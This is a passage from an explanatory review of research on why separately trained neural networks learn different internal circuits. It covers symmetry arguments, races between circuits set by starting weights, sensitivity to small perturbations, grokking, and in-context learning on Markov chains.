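*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this argument to work out which symmetries different optimisers preserve. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) extends it to random batches and to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. With random batches, individual runs no longer mirror each other exactly, but the probabilities of their results still match.

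Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, respects swaps and sign flips but not general rotations. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). Swapping the weights makes the gradient (4, 3) and leaves the step at (1, 1), while flipping the first weight's sign makes the gradient (−3, 4) and the step (−1, 1). In both cases the step changes in the same way as the weights. But a rotation that turns the gradient into (5, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), which is parallel to the gradient. The original step was not parallel to its gradient, so rotating it would not give (1, 0), and the two runs separate from the first step.

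| Change to the weights | Starting weights that respect it | Does gradient descent respect it? | Does Adam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two heads | Independent, from one distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Flip the sign of a query coordinate and its key coordinate | Symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate the query and key coordinates of a head | Independent and Gaussian | Yes | No |
| Double the queries and halve the keys | None of the usual ones | No | No |

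The last row has a counterpart in the two-weight model, where (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) are equally accurate solutions but not equally likely ones. Under the equations above, $u^2 - v^2$ never changes, so a run that starts with two small weights ends near (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and practically never reaches (10, 0.1).

Symmetries of the task need a slightly different version of the argument. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the function that a network learns from data $D$. They call training equivariant if

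$$\mathcal{A}(D) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(gD)\circ g$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". In tic-tac-toe, this means that training on rotated games and then rotating each test game produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as ordinary training. If the data contain all eight versions of every game equally often, then $gD = D$, and a model and its rotated copies are equally likely.

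Training can be equivariant even when the architecture is not symmetric. A single tic-tac-toe transformer may treat the left and right edges of the board very differently, but over many runs, models that favour the left edge should be as common as models that favour the right.

The same reasoning applies to the frequencies of clock-face adders. On a 59-hour clock, multiplying every number by any whole number from 1 to 58 is a valid relabelling. Doubling turns a model that uses frequency 2 into one that uses frequency 1, and some multiplier turns any frequency into any other. If the three conditions hold, all 29 distinct frequencies are equally likely, and no further explanation is needed for why one run uses frequency 17 and another doesn't.

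But such a model usually trains on only part of the addition table. If each run trains on its own random part, the 29 frequencies are still equally likely across runs. If all runs share the same part, that part may make certain frequencies more likely in every run.

### Why symmetry can't choose between families

On a 66-hour clock, a multiplier must share no factor with 66 other than 1, or it would give two hours the same label. These multipliers can't turn frequency 22, which repeats every three hours, into frequency 1, which repeats only every 66. Symmetry therefore doesn't predict that the two are equally common, and it can't explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks more often learned frequencies that repeat exactly before the clock completes a turn.

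The symmetry argument only compares copies of the same solution, so it can explain variety within a family but not why one family is learned more often than another. If the three conditions hold, mirror-image outcomes must be equally common, so unequal frequencies show that two outcomes are not mirror images. For example, when Gatmiry and colleagues gave both layers the same starting scale, 26% of sorting runs became two-stage, which is almost five standard deviations below an even split of 100 seeds. Finding equal frequencies would not prove that two outcomes are mirror images, because two unrelated methods can happen to be equally common at a particular setting, such as a certain model width.

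The sorting models also behave differently, which is a second reason to rule out mirror images. A symmetry of the architecture preserves every output, so it cannot turn a model that fails on long lists into one that succeeds. Relabelling the numbers 1 to 256 can't either, because the only relabelling that preserves their order leaves every number unchanged.

One reply is that families can differ in how much symmetry they keep, and therefore in how many copies they have. If the architecture has $|G|$ symmetries and $|H|$ of them leave a given solution unchanged, that solution has

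$$n = \frac{|G|}{|H|}$$

copies. A layer with eight different heads has 40,320. If only three heads do any work and the other five are identical, swapping those five changes nothing, and the number falls to 8!/5! = 336. If every copy of both solutions were equally likely, the first would be 120 times as common.

But copies of different solutions may not be equally likely. Training might reach one of the 336 copies from a far wider range of starting weights than it reaches any of the 40,320. Idle heads in a trained model also rarely have exactly the same weights. Counting copies therefore cannot predict which family training will produce without some knowledge of how training changes the weights.

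Symmetry may still affect the competition by delaying some solutions. Very small starting weights are close to a highly symmetric state, since all heads in a layer are identical when its weights are zero. In the two-weight model, leaving such a state took time of order $\ln(1/|s|)$. Training may have to leave fewer of these states to reach a solution that keeps more of the symmetry, so that solution could appear earlier.

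Researchers can sometimes check how much symmetry a model has kept. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that if a network's function has a symmetry, and the function determines the weights up to symmetries of the architecture, then every layer has the symmetry too. In a tic-tac-toe model that meets both conditions, rotating the board would have the same effect as rearranging the heads. If one head attended to the top row, another would attend to the right-hand column in the same way. The result doesn't cover models with idle or duplicate heads, because the function doesn't determine their weights.

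### Enforcing the symmetry of a task

If much of the variety between trained models comes from arbitrary coordinates, removing the freedom to choose them should make the models' weights easier to read. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris et al., 2026) tests this on a classification task. Each prompt contains 64 points, each with seven features and a label from one of three classes, followed by one unlabelled point. The labelling rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Reordering the features or renaming the classes doesn't change the problem.

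Lutz and colleagues enforced these symmetries inside a transformer that had only attention layers, with one head each. At every layer they shuffled the feature and label coordinates with a random permutation $P$, applied attention, and reversed the shuffle:

$$Z' = Z + \text{Attn}(ZP)\,P^{\top}$$

They drew a new permutation each time the model ran, so only a computation that works in every order could succeed. A fixed permutation would have achieved nothing, because the layer's weights could have adapted to it.

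The weights of an ordinary model showed little visible structure, while those of the symmetric model were close to a simple pattern with two numbers per matrix. From this pattern Lutz and colleagues extracted a rule. Each labelled point attends to points with similar features and the same label,

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^{\top} + \gamma YY^{\top}\right)$$

where $X$ holds the features and $Y$ the labels. The layer then adds the weighted averages $AX$ and $AY$, each multiplied by a constant, to the features and labels. Repeating this step pulls the classes apart, and the unlabelled point drifts towards one of them.

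The symmetric and ordinary models responded to small changes in the unlabelled point in almost the same way, with a rank correlation above 0.95. The correlation was about 0.8 for the influence of individual examples. Both correlations were as high as those between two ordinary models from different runs. The extracted rule accounted for about 90% of the variation in the ordinary model's outputs.

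This is fairly good evidence that the ordinary models follow a similar rule in less convenient coordinates. It is not proof, because the symmetric model was trained separately. Its constraint also rules out any method that treats the features unequally, so studying it can't show whether some ordinary runs used such a method.

### Measuring symmetry during training

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that models solve unseen examples once they have learned the task's symmetries. For addition, they tested whether a model gives the same predictions for $x+y$ and $y+x$, and whether it is consistent between $(x+y)+z$ and $x+(y+z)$. For models trained to find distances in graphs, they checked whether the predicted distances add up along a shortest path. For models trained to compare people by age or height, they checked whether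 a model that predicts A is older than B and B is older than C also predicts that A is older than C. Several of these are consistency rules rather than symmetries in this section's sense, since they don't transform one example into another.

To measure violations, Hwang and Park compared the two predictions $p$ and $q$ that should agree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

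Over 20 runs per task, models generally reached perfect test accuracy when this number fell below a level that differed between tasks. The models memorised the training examples first, then became consistent, and finally arranged their embeddings in shapes such as circles and grids. On modular addition, a small network without attention reached perfect accuracy even without weight decay. Hwang and Park conclude that weight decay mainly simplifies the representations afterwards.

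The threshold is weak evidence that symmetry causes the improvement. The correct answers to $x+y$ and $y+x$ are the same, so a model that learns both will become consistent whatever caused it to learn them. Adding a penalty for inconsistency to the loss is a better test. The penalty consistently shortened the time to perfect accuracy, by a factor of up to 100 without weight decay. But it also gives the model information about unseen questions. If 8 + 6 is in the training data and 6 + 8 is not, the penalty almost gives the model the missing answer by pushing the two predictions to agree.

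This measure also cannot show which of two correct methods a model uses. The Clock and Pizza formulas both stay the same when $a$ and $b$ are swapped, so a model that uses either one passes the test.

### Heads and single nodes that specialise

Rosner and colleagues looked for symmetry breaking inside BERT-6, a six-layer language model they trained on 90,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia to predict hidden tokens. Nothing in the architecture assigns particular tokens to particular heads. They trained a classifier on the output of the last attention layer, then silenced every head but one. On average, a single head correctly predicted 3,507 different tokens at least once, while all twelve heads together predicted 23,188.

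They repeated the test with single nodes, the individual numbers that make up a head's output. From one node, the classifier could predict 3.7 tokens on average, with an accuracy of 0.41 on those tokens, compared with 0.27 for guessing among them. However, with only one number as its input, the classifier could do little more than give one of these few answers for almost every input, and only about 3% of those answers were correct.

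The evidence that heads specialise as units is also limited. Sixty-four nodes from random heads could predict about as many tokens as the 64 nodes of one head, so the boundaries between heads seem to matter little. All the results come from one pre-trained model, so they do not test the prediction from symmetry that a different seed would give the same set of tokens to a different head or node.

### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

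In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) removed the freedom to rotate a head's coordinates. They added an untrained random vector $b_Q$ to every query and another, $b_V$, to every value. They drew new vectors for each batch, because a single fixed direction would still have allowed rotations around it.

They trained language models with 124 million parameters using four optimisers. ECD is a method from physics that conserves a form of energy, SGDM is gradient descent with momentum, and SOAP and AdamW adapt their steps to past gradients. The table gives the lower loss from two seeds.

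| Optimiser | Respects rotations, at least roughly? | Loss with ordinary attention | Loss with added biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | Yes | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGDM | Yes | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | Yes | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | No | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimisers that respect rotations improved, and AdamW got worse. Silverstein and colleagues explain the gain for ECD with a conserved quantity similar to angular momentum. This quantity can keep the weights turning along an orbit, where the outputs don't change. Because the total energy is fixed, that motion leaves less speed for reducing the loss. So a symmetry can affect how well a model trains even if it has no effect on the model's function.

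The size of the effect depends on other details. With a different activation function in the MLP layers, the average gain for ECD fell from 0.49 to 0.03. The change in scores on a set of logic puzzles was not statistically significant.

The biases also gave every head a shared direction. They multiply a token's attention weight by $e^{k\cdot b_Q}$ before normalisation, where $k$ is the token's key vector, so a head can give a group of tokens more attention by aligning their keys with the average bias. Silverstein and colleagues compared 12 ECD models that differed in seed and other settings. All 12 used this to favour words that begin sentences, and 11 favoured question words. The models used the shared direction in similar ways, but the study did not compare the rest of their circuits.

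## How do the starting weights decide which circuit wins?

Even if two circuits are equally likely over many runs, they rarely start a given run with exactly equal strength. Training can turn a small difference between them into a large one, as a model with two numbers shows.

### A race between two circuits

Suppose that each circuit has three parts in a row, and that a signal passing through is multiplied by the strength of each part. If every part of one circuit has strength $x$ and every part of the other has strength $y$, the circuits contribute $x^3$ and $y^3$ to the output. The correct output is 1, so the loss is

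$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x^3 - y^3)^2$$

Let $r = 1 - x^3 - y^3$ be the remaining error. When gradient descent takes very small steps,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 3r\,x^2, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 3r\,y^2$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{1}{x} = \frac{d}{dt}\frac{1}{y} = -3r$$

The reciprocals of $x$ and $y$ fall by equal amounts, so the difference between them never changes. If $x$ starts at 0.11 and $y$ at 0.10, the reciprocals are 9.09 and 10, and the difference is 0.91. The circuits initially contribute 57% and 43% of the output. Training ends when $x^3 + y^3 = 1$, which happens here at $x = 0.95$ and $y = 0.51$. The circuits then contribute about 87% and 13%.

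The number of parts matters because each part grows in proportion to the product of the others. The table shows the race rerun with the same starting strengths.

| Parts per circuit | What stays constant | Shares at the start | Shares at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x - y$ | 52:48 | 50.5:49.5 |
| 2 | $x/y$ | 55:45 | 55:45 |
| 3 | $1/y - 1/x$ | 57:43 | 87:13 |
| 4 | $1/y^2 - 1/x^2$ | 59:41 | 99.7:0.3 |

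*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports a similar dependence on depth in simulated linear networks with two pathways. An early deficit in one pathway led the other to learn more of the task, and this effect grew stronger as depth increased from 2 to 13 layers.

The same relative lead produces a more uneven result when both circuits start weaker. With three parts and the same 10% lead, starting strengths of 0.55 and 0.50 give final shares of 61% and 39%, while 0.011 and 0.010 give 99.9% and 0.1%. Circuits that start weaker have further to grow, so the gap has more time to widen.

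This model assumes that the circuits share no parts, the parts of each circuit start equal, both circuits learn at the same speed, and the steps are tiny. Unequal speeds can reverse the result. If $y$ grows twice as fast for a given strength and error, its reciprocal falls twice as fast, and $y$ ends with 99% of the output despite its weaker start. If $y$ is only about 12% faster, the circuits tie. When both circuits start small, the one with the larger product of starting strength and speed is likely to win.

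The starting weights can themselves make the speeds unequal. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons, each of which forms its own pathway from input to output. For a neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $h$, the imbalance $\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ stays constant during training, and learning speeds up with

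$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the relationship between input and output. For $s = 1$, $k$ is 2 in a balanced pathway and 3.6 in one with an imbalance of 3. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has begun to learn, a single neuron does the whole task.

Large steps can partly reverse one pathway's dominance over another. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how sharply the loss curves around different solutions. For two pathways of three layers each and a target of 1, the curvature is 3 if only one pathway contributes and about 2.4 if both contribute equally. Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, because it overshoots the minimum. With a step size of 0.75, that limit is about 2.7, so it can't stay at the one-pathway solution.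 In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway still dominated early on, but the overshooting then increased the other's contribution. They saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two pathways, which is still much simpler than a transformer.

### Three places for an induction head

Real circuits can share parts, which makes it harder to predict the winner from their starting strengths. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, using induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Each prompt contained four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair. For example, the answer to "A B, C D, E F, G H, C" is D.

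The circuit's two heads must be in different layers, so a transformer with three layers and one head per layer has three ways to place them. Musat and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the strength of attention to the previous token, $\beta$ for the strength of matching in the later head, and $\gamma$ for how strongly the output matrix reads the retrieved token.

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Matching head | Strengths it needs |
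|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | $\alpha, \beta', \gamma'$ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | $\alpha', \beta'', \gamma'$ |

All three circuits use the same method in different places, so they belong to one solution family. This experiment is about how the starting weights determine where a circuit forms, not which algorithm a model learns.

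A handful of strengths can describe the whole model because of symmetry. Renaming the tokens consistently, or shifting the positions of the pairs, leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged. The average gradient must have the same symmetry, which very few matrices have. For example, a matrix unaffected by renaming the tokens can only map a token to itself or to its usual partner, if it has one. Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start as a combination of these few matrices, gradient descent on the average loss keeps them that way.

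For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the resulting space has 28 dimensions: 4 for the first layer's attention, 16 for the second's and 8 for the output. Only four dimensions grew appreciably in training. Three were the parts of an induction head, and the fourth predicted a token's usual partner from memory, which can slow the induction head down. When Musat and colleagues removed the other 24 dimensions after each training step, the model learned in nearly the same way.

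The theorem rests on six assumptions. Three concern the data:

- tokens with usual partners are interchangeable;
- each pair has a random position;
- rare tokens receive new embeddings in every sequence, so a model can't memorise them.

The other three concern the model:

- the embeddings are at right angles to one another;
- the query and key matrices of a head act as one trainable matrix;
- the output-value part of each head is fixed and writes to its own separate part of the residual stream.

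The last assumption is the furthest from ordinary practice, since transformers normally train these matrices as well. The theorem also doesn't prove that a model with ordinary random weights moves towards this space, although Musat and colleagues observed this in their experiments.

To map which starting weights lead to which circuit, they trained several thousand three-layer models restricted to the seven strengths in the table. They drew the starting values of $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set the other five to zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

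The circuit with the largest starting strengths doesn't always win. A large $\beta''$ mostly favours the circuit that contains it, in layers 2 and 3. But a large $\beta$, which is part of the circuit in layers 1 and 2, also helps the circuit in layers 1 and 3. And the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need both a large $\beta$ and a large $\beta''$, even though $\beta''$ is part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

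Musat and colleagues explain the map by cooperation and competition between circuits. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share $\alpha$ and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses those layers differently and competes with both. A large $\beta''$ would strengthen that circuit, which would then hold back the one in layers 1 and 3 and make it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to grow. The boundaries on the map fit this account, because they are sharp between competing circuits and gradual between the two that cooperate.

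This explanation is plausible, and the training curves of 12 runs appear to support it, but it was proposed after the result was known. Shared parts alone would not have predicted the result, because the circuit in layers 1 and 3 shares $\gamma'$ with the circuit in layers 2 and 3, and the two still compete. Holding $\alpha'$ at zero, which disables the circuit in layers 2 and 3, would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, a large $\beta''$ should then no longer help the circuit in layers 1 and 2.

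The map also covers only two of the seven starting values. In an ordinary run, all seven would vary, along with the many weights outside this space.

### Which frequency a neuron keeps

In modular addition, different frequencies compete within each neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention to add modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights were a mixture of waves of all 11 possible frequencies. After training, each of the 512 neurons had essentially one frequency left.

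For each frequency in a neuron, let $u$ be the size of the wave in the input weights and $v$ its size in the output weights. The waves also have phases, $\phi$ for the input and $\psi$ for the output. In a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, as in the Pizza method, so the mismatch is $D = 2\phi - \psi$. While the weights are small, a network of $p$ hours follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx 2p\,uv\cos D, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} \approx p\,u^2\cos D$$

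$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4v - \frac{u^2}{v}\right)\sin D$$

These equations describe a race like the one between $x$ and $y$. They assume that a neuron squares its input, so a frequency contributes in proportion to $u^2v$, a product of three factors. Larger waves therefore increase their lead over smaller ones. A frequency grows at the full rate if its mismatch is 0°, starts at half that rate at 60°, and shrinks at first above 90°. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, the mismatch then falls towards zero, unless it is exactly 180°, so a frequency that began badly aligned can grow later. By that time, another frequency may be much larger.

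He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as the clock gets larger. The proof requires squared activations, small starting weights and training on the complete addition table. When the starting magnitudes differ, a frequency with a larger magnitude can dominate despite a worse mismatch, so predicting the winner requires both the magnitudes and the mismatches.

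The simulations are consistent with this. In one neuron that He and colleagues followed, the winning frequency started with a fairly large magnitude and a small mismatch. When they varied both quantities, the same combination produced the largest waves after 10,000 steps. With the more common ReLU activation, a neuron that starts with one frequency mostly keeps it, but small waves appear at multiples of that frequency. The equations are therefore only approximate for the networks researchers usually train.

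This rule applies to single neurons. In the 512-neuron network, each of the 11 frequencies won in at least one neuron, so the starting weights determined which neurons had which frequency. The rule alone does not explain why smaller sets of frequencies survive in other networks, such as the clock-face transformers.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the starting embedding predicts which frequencies survive in the network as a whole. Their networks had learned embeddings and two hidden layers, and typically three to five frequencies survived. For each of ten starting embeddings, they ran 50 trials with different starting weights in the other layers and different training examples. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

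Ding and colleagues also changed the strength of one frequency directly. When it was much stronger than the rest, it survived almost every time, and when it was much weaker, it rarely did. This is good evidence that starting strength affects survival, because nothing else about the embedding had changed. The effect is still probabilistic. In another test, they gave two frequencies a head start and set the others almost to zero, and one of the others sometimes recovered.

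Starting strength and early growth together distinguished the frequencies that survived from the rest with 83.8% accuracy, which may be barely better than predicting that none survive. The 59-hour clock used in several experiments has 29 frequencies, so if five survive, that prediction is correct for 83% of them. Unless the test had similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors, the 83.8% figure adds little to the evidence from the correlation and the direct intervention.

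One frequency was not enough to solve the task in these networks, two still left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. A frequency's chance of winning may therefore also depend on which others are growing, as with the induction heads.

The learning rule influences the outcome too. The equal learning signals that Sager and colleagues used also spread the computation over more frequencies, so a forecast based on starting weights is valid only for a particular way of training.

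### The overall scale of the starting weights

Multiplying every starting weight by the same number preserves the relative strengths that all these races depend on, but it can still change what a model learns. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this in transformers.

The models had to apply two operations in a row to a number. The tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 had correct answers in training. The pair (3, 4) had a deliberately wrong answer, which subtracted 6 instead of 10. The pair (4, 3) never appeared in training.

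A model's answer for the missing pair shows what it has learned. Given the number 50, a model that composes the two operations answers 40, while one that treats 4, 3 as the same pair as 3, 4 repeats the exception and answers 44. Models generally answered 40 when their starting weights were small and 44 when they were larger. Deep models with still larger starting weights did poorly even on pairs from the training data.

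The two solutions also process the prompt differently. In a two-layer model that answers 44, the first layer combines both operation tokens, so the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) get the same internal representation, and the second layer brings in the number. The models that answer 40 learn a separate mapping for each operation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small starting weights favour separate mappings because a model has to build up its complexity gradually, and four operations are simpler than ten unordered pairs. The embeddings support this hypothesis, since the numbers were arranged in order of size when the starting weights were small but had no clear structure when they were large.

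For each seed, Zhang and colleagues trained at nine learning rates and kept the best score for each of the two answers. They then averaged these scores over three seeds. The averages show which answer a given scale can produce, not how often it does so at a typical learning rate. Moderate increases in the learning rate and in weight decay also favoured composition. GPT-2 models showed a similar trend with scale over four runs.

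Smaller starting weights do not always lead to better algorithms. In the sorting models, changing the overall scale of the weights had an irregular effect, unlike changing the relative scale of the two layers.

### When does the outcome become fixed?

The starting values decide whether $x$ or $y$ wins the race, but the initial gap is only 0.01, so adding 0.02 to $y$ would reverse the order. When $x$ has grown to 0.25, $y$ is at 0.20, and adding 0.02 is no longer enough. The loss has fallen by only about 4% by then, so a run can become hard to redirect well before its loss drops much.

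Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes in real networks. They trained a network up to some point, made a copy, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both to the end on the same batches with all other randomness held fixed. They then compared the two sets of final weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, using the loss barrier:

$$\max_{0<a<1}\left[\ell\big(a\theta + (1-a)\theta'\big) - a\,\ell(\theta) - (1-a)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

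Here $\ell$ is the training loss. The barrier is near zero if every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the networks themselves, and high if the loss rises for mixtures in between.

At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. By 0.5% of the way through, the same kinds of change had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes of about a tenth of the initialisation scale still produced a barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

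A barrier could arise merely because the copies had the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the networks, but it didn't lower the barriers. This isn't conclusive, since the search might have missed the best reordering. However, the networks' internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes.

These networks classified images, and further experiments fine-tuned pre-trained image and language models, but none of the tasks was algorithmic. A barrier also does not show that two networks use different methods, since two clock-face adders with different frequencies would probably have one between them. The timing may not carry over to algorithmic tasks either, because in some of the language models, more pre-training made fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes, not less. For algorithmic tasks, the closest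 evidence is the experiment with two groups, whose outcome also became stable partway through training.

If one weight can redirect a run, a rounding error might too. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an undated release of training runs, describes a possible case. Two one-layer transformers learned addition modulo 113 with the same settings, seed and training examples. One ended with four main frequencies (21, 26, 34 and 44) and answered every test question correctly. The other had a fifth, frequency 6, and scored 99.84%.

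575-lab attributes the difference to the graphics processor, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and 40,000 training steps can amplify such differences. This explanation is likely, given how sensitive other networks are to small changes, but repeating the runs with a fixed order of addition would test it directly.

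The release concludes that the seed doesn't determine the number and identity of the frequencies. This is strictly true, but the two runs agree far more than chance would predict. All four of one run's frequencies are among the other's five, which would happen only about once in 73,000 tries if the four were picked at random from the 56 possible frequencies. The seed apparently determined most of the outcome, through the starting weights, the choice of training examples or both.

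Frequency 6 was also borderline. In the run that ended without it, it grew until about epoch 9,000, when it accounted for 2.8% of the variation in the embeddings, and had almost disappeared by epoch 15,000. Frequency 34 had formed a clean circle by epoch 4,100. So the frequencies in a single run may become fixed at different times, and a rounding error may be able to change only those not yet fixed.

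## Do models change from one solution to another during training?

In one clock-face adder, frequency 6 grew and then almost disappeared, which was a small change within the same method. Some models switch to a different method during training.

"Switching" can mean that one run changes its method during training, or that separate runs end with different methods. Changes within a run explain differences between runs only if all the runs go through the same methods in the same order at different speeds, and training stops before the slowest have finished.

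Suppose every run begins with method A and changes to method B at a step that depends on the seed. If half the runs have changed by step 10,000, a researcher who stops there finds an even split, while one who waits for the last run to change finds only method B. The researcher who stops at step 10,000 would also find an even split if half the runs had settled permanently on each method early in training, but that split would still be there at step 100,000.

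### Grokking

The best-known change within a run is grokking, the late jump from memorising training examples to solving unseen ones. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three stages in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The model first memorises its training examples. A wave-based circuit then grows alongside the memorised answers while accuracy on unseen examples stays low. In the last stage, clean-up, the memorised answers fade and accuracy on unseen examples jumps.

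To follow the two methods separately, they removed the main waves from the model's outputs and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing the waves had little effect early in training, but it raised the loss more and more as training went on. This increase began well before accuracy on unseen examples jumped, so the sudden jump comes at the end of a gradual change in the model.

A model that has memorised its training examples has little to gain from a second method unless something penalises the first. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, does this. Suppose that memorised answers contribute $m$ to the correct logit and the general circuit contributes $g$. The training loss depends only on the total $m + g$, but the two contributions can differ in cost:

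$$\text{penalty} = a\,m^2 + b\,g^2$$

For a fixed total $m + g$, the penalty is smallest when $m/g = b/a$. If $a$ is nine times $b$, the mixture with the smallest penalty is 10% memorisation and 90% general circuit. A larger training set raises $a$, because the model has more answers to store, but it doesn't raise $b$. Weight decay isn't always necessary, however, because Hwang and Park's small network learned modular addition without it.

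Two models trained from different seeds can look different if only one has grokked, meaning that it has switched from memorizing the training data to a solution that generalizes. More training should remove that difference, although the two models may still use different frequencies.

### From counting tokens to counting pairs

Other changes happen in models that learn in context, which means they use information in the prompt without changing their weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains with ten possible tokens. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for the next token. Every sequence came from a single chain, which the prompt did not identify.

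Suppose the prompt is A B A B A C A B A. One-point statistics are the frequencies of single tokens. Five of the nine tokens are A, so a model that uses only one-point statistics gives A the highest probability. Two-point statistics are the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens. B followed A three times out of four, so a model that uses two-point statistics gives B a probability of about 75%. Both methods work on chains that the model has never seen.

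A model can also use either kind of statistic to identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the prompt, then retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. This memorising method needs a shorter prompt, but it fails on new chains.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already identified these four methods in the same kind of task. They found that the amount of training and the length of the prompt help to decide which one wins. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits and found three routes through training:

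| Number of chains | Route |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Counts tokens, then memorises |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts tokens, then counts pairs, then memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts tokens, then counts pairs |

The attention layers change along with the predictions. While a model counts tokens, its first layer spreads attention over the whole sequence. When it starts counting pairs, the first layer attends to the previous token and the second becomes an induction head. If the model later memorises the chains, the first layer still attends to the previous token, but the second stops matching tokens and averages information about all the pairs in the sequence. An MLP then uses this average to retrieve the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from a different chain, the model predicted as if the prompt had come from that chain.

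The change from tokens to pairs looks abrupt because the loss stays nearly flat beforehand. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of attention to the previous token and $\beta$ the strength of matching in the second layer. In a simplified transformer, these grow on the plateau at the rates

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $F$ and $I$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. Both strengths drift upwards from the start. Once they are large enough, the softmax concentrates attention on the matching tokens and the loss falls sharply.

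When only the last prediction counts towards the loss, the plateau should last for a time proportional to $N/H_N$, so lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make it about 3.3 times as long. Experiments with basic gradient descent matched this formula, but more elaborate optimisers and position encodings have effects that the theory omits. Runs with different seeds should leave the plateau at roughly similar times, because a steady drift ends it rather than a rare chance event.

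Near the lower threshold, however, the seed matters a great deal. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains. Some began counting pairs early, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps. The explanation is a race like those in the previous section. If two circuits make predictions $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$, and the model mixes them as

$$\hat\pi = \theta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

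then training raises $\theta$ whenever circuit $a$ is the better predictor. The gradient that reaches circuit $a$ also carries a factor of $\theta$, so a small early lead brings faster learning.

Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the pair-counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold. The slowdown is especially good evidence for a race because it changed how fast the circuit learned but not what the model could represent.

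The split at 94 chains may still be temporary. Below the upper threshold, models that count pairs should eventually memorise too, so both groups of seeds would reach the same method with enough training. In this case, the method a researcher finds depends on both the seed and when training stops.

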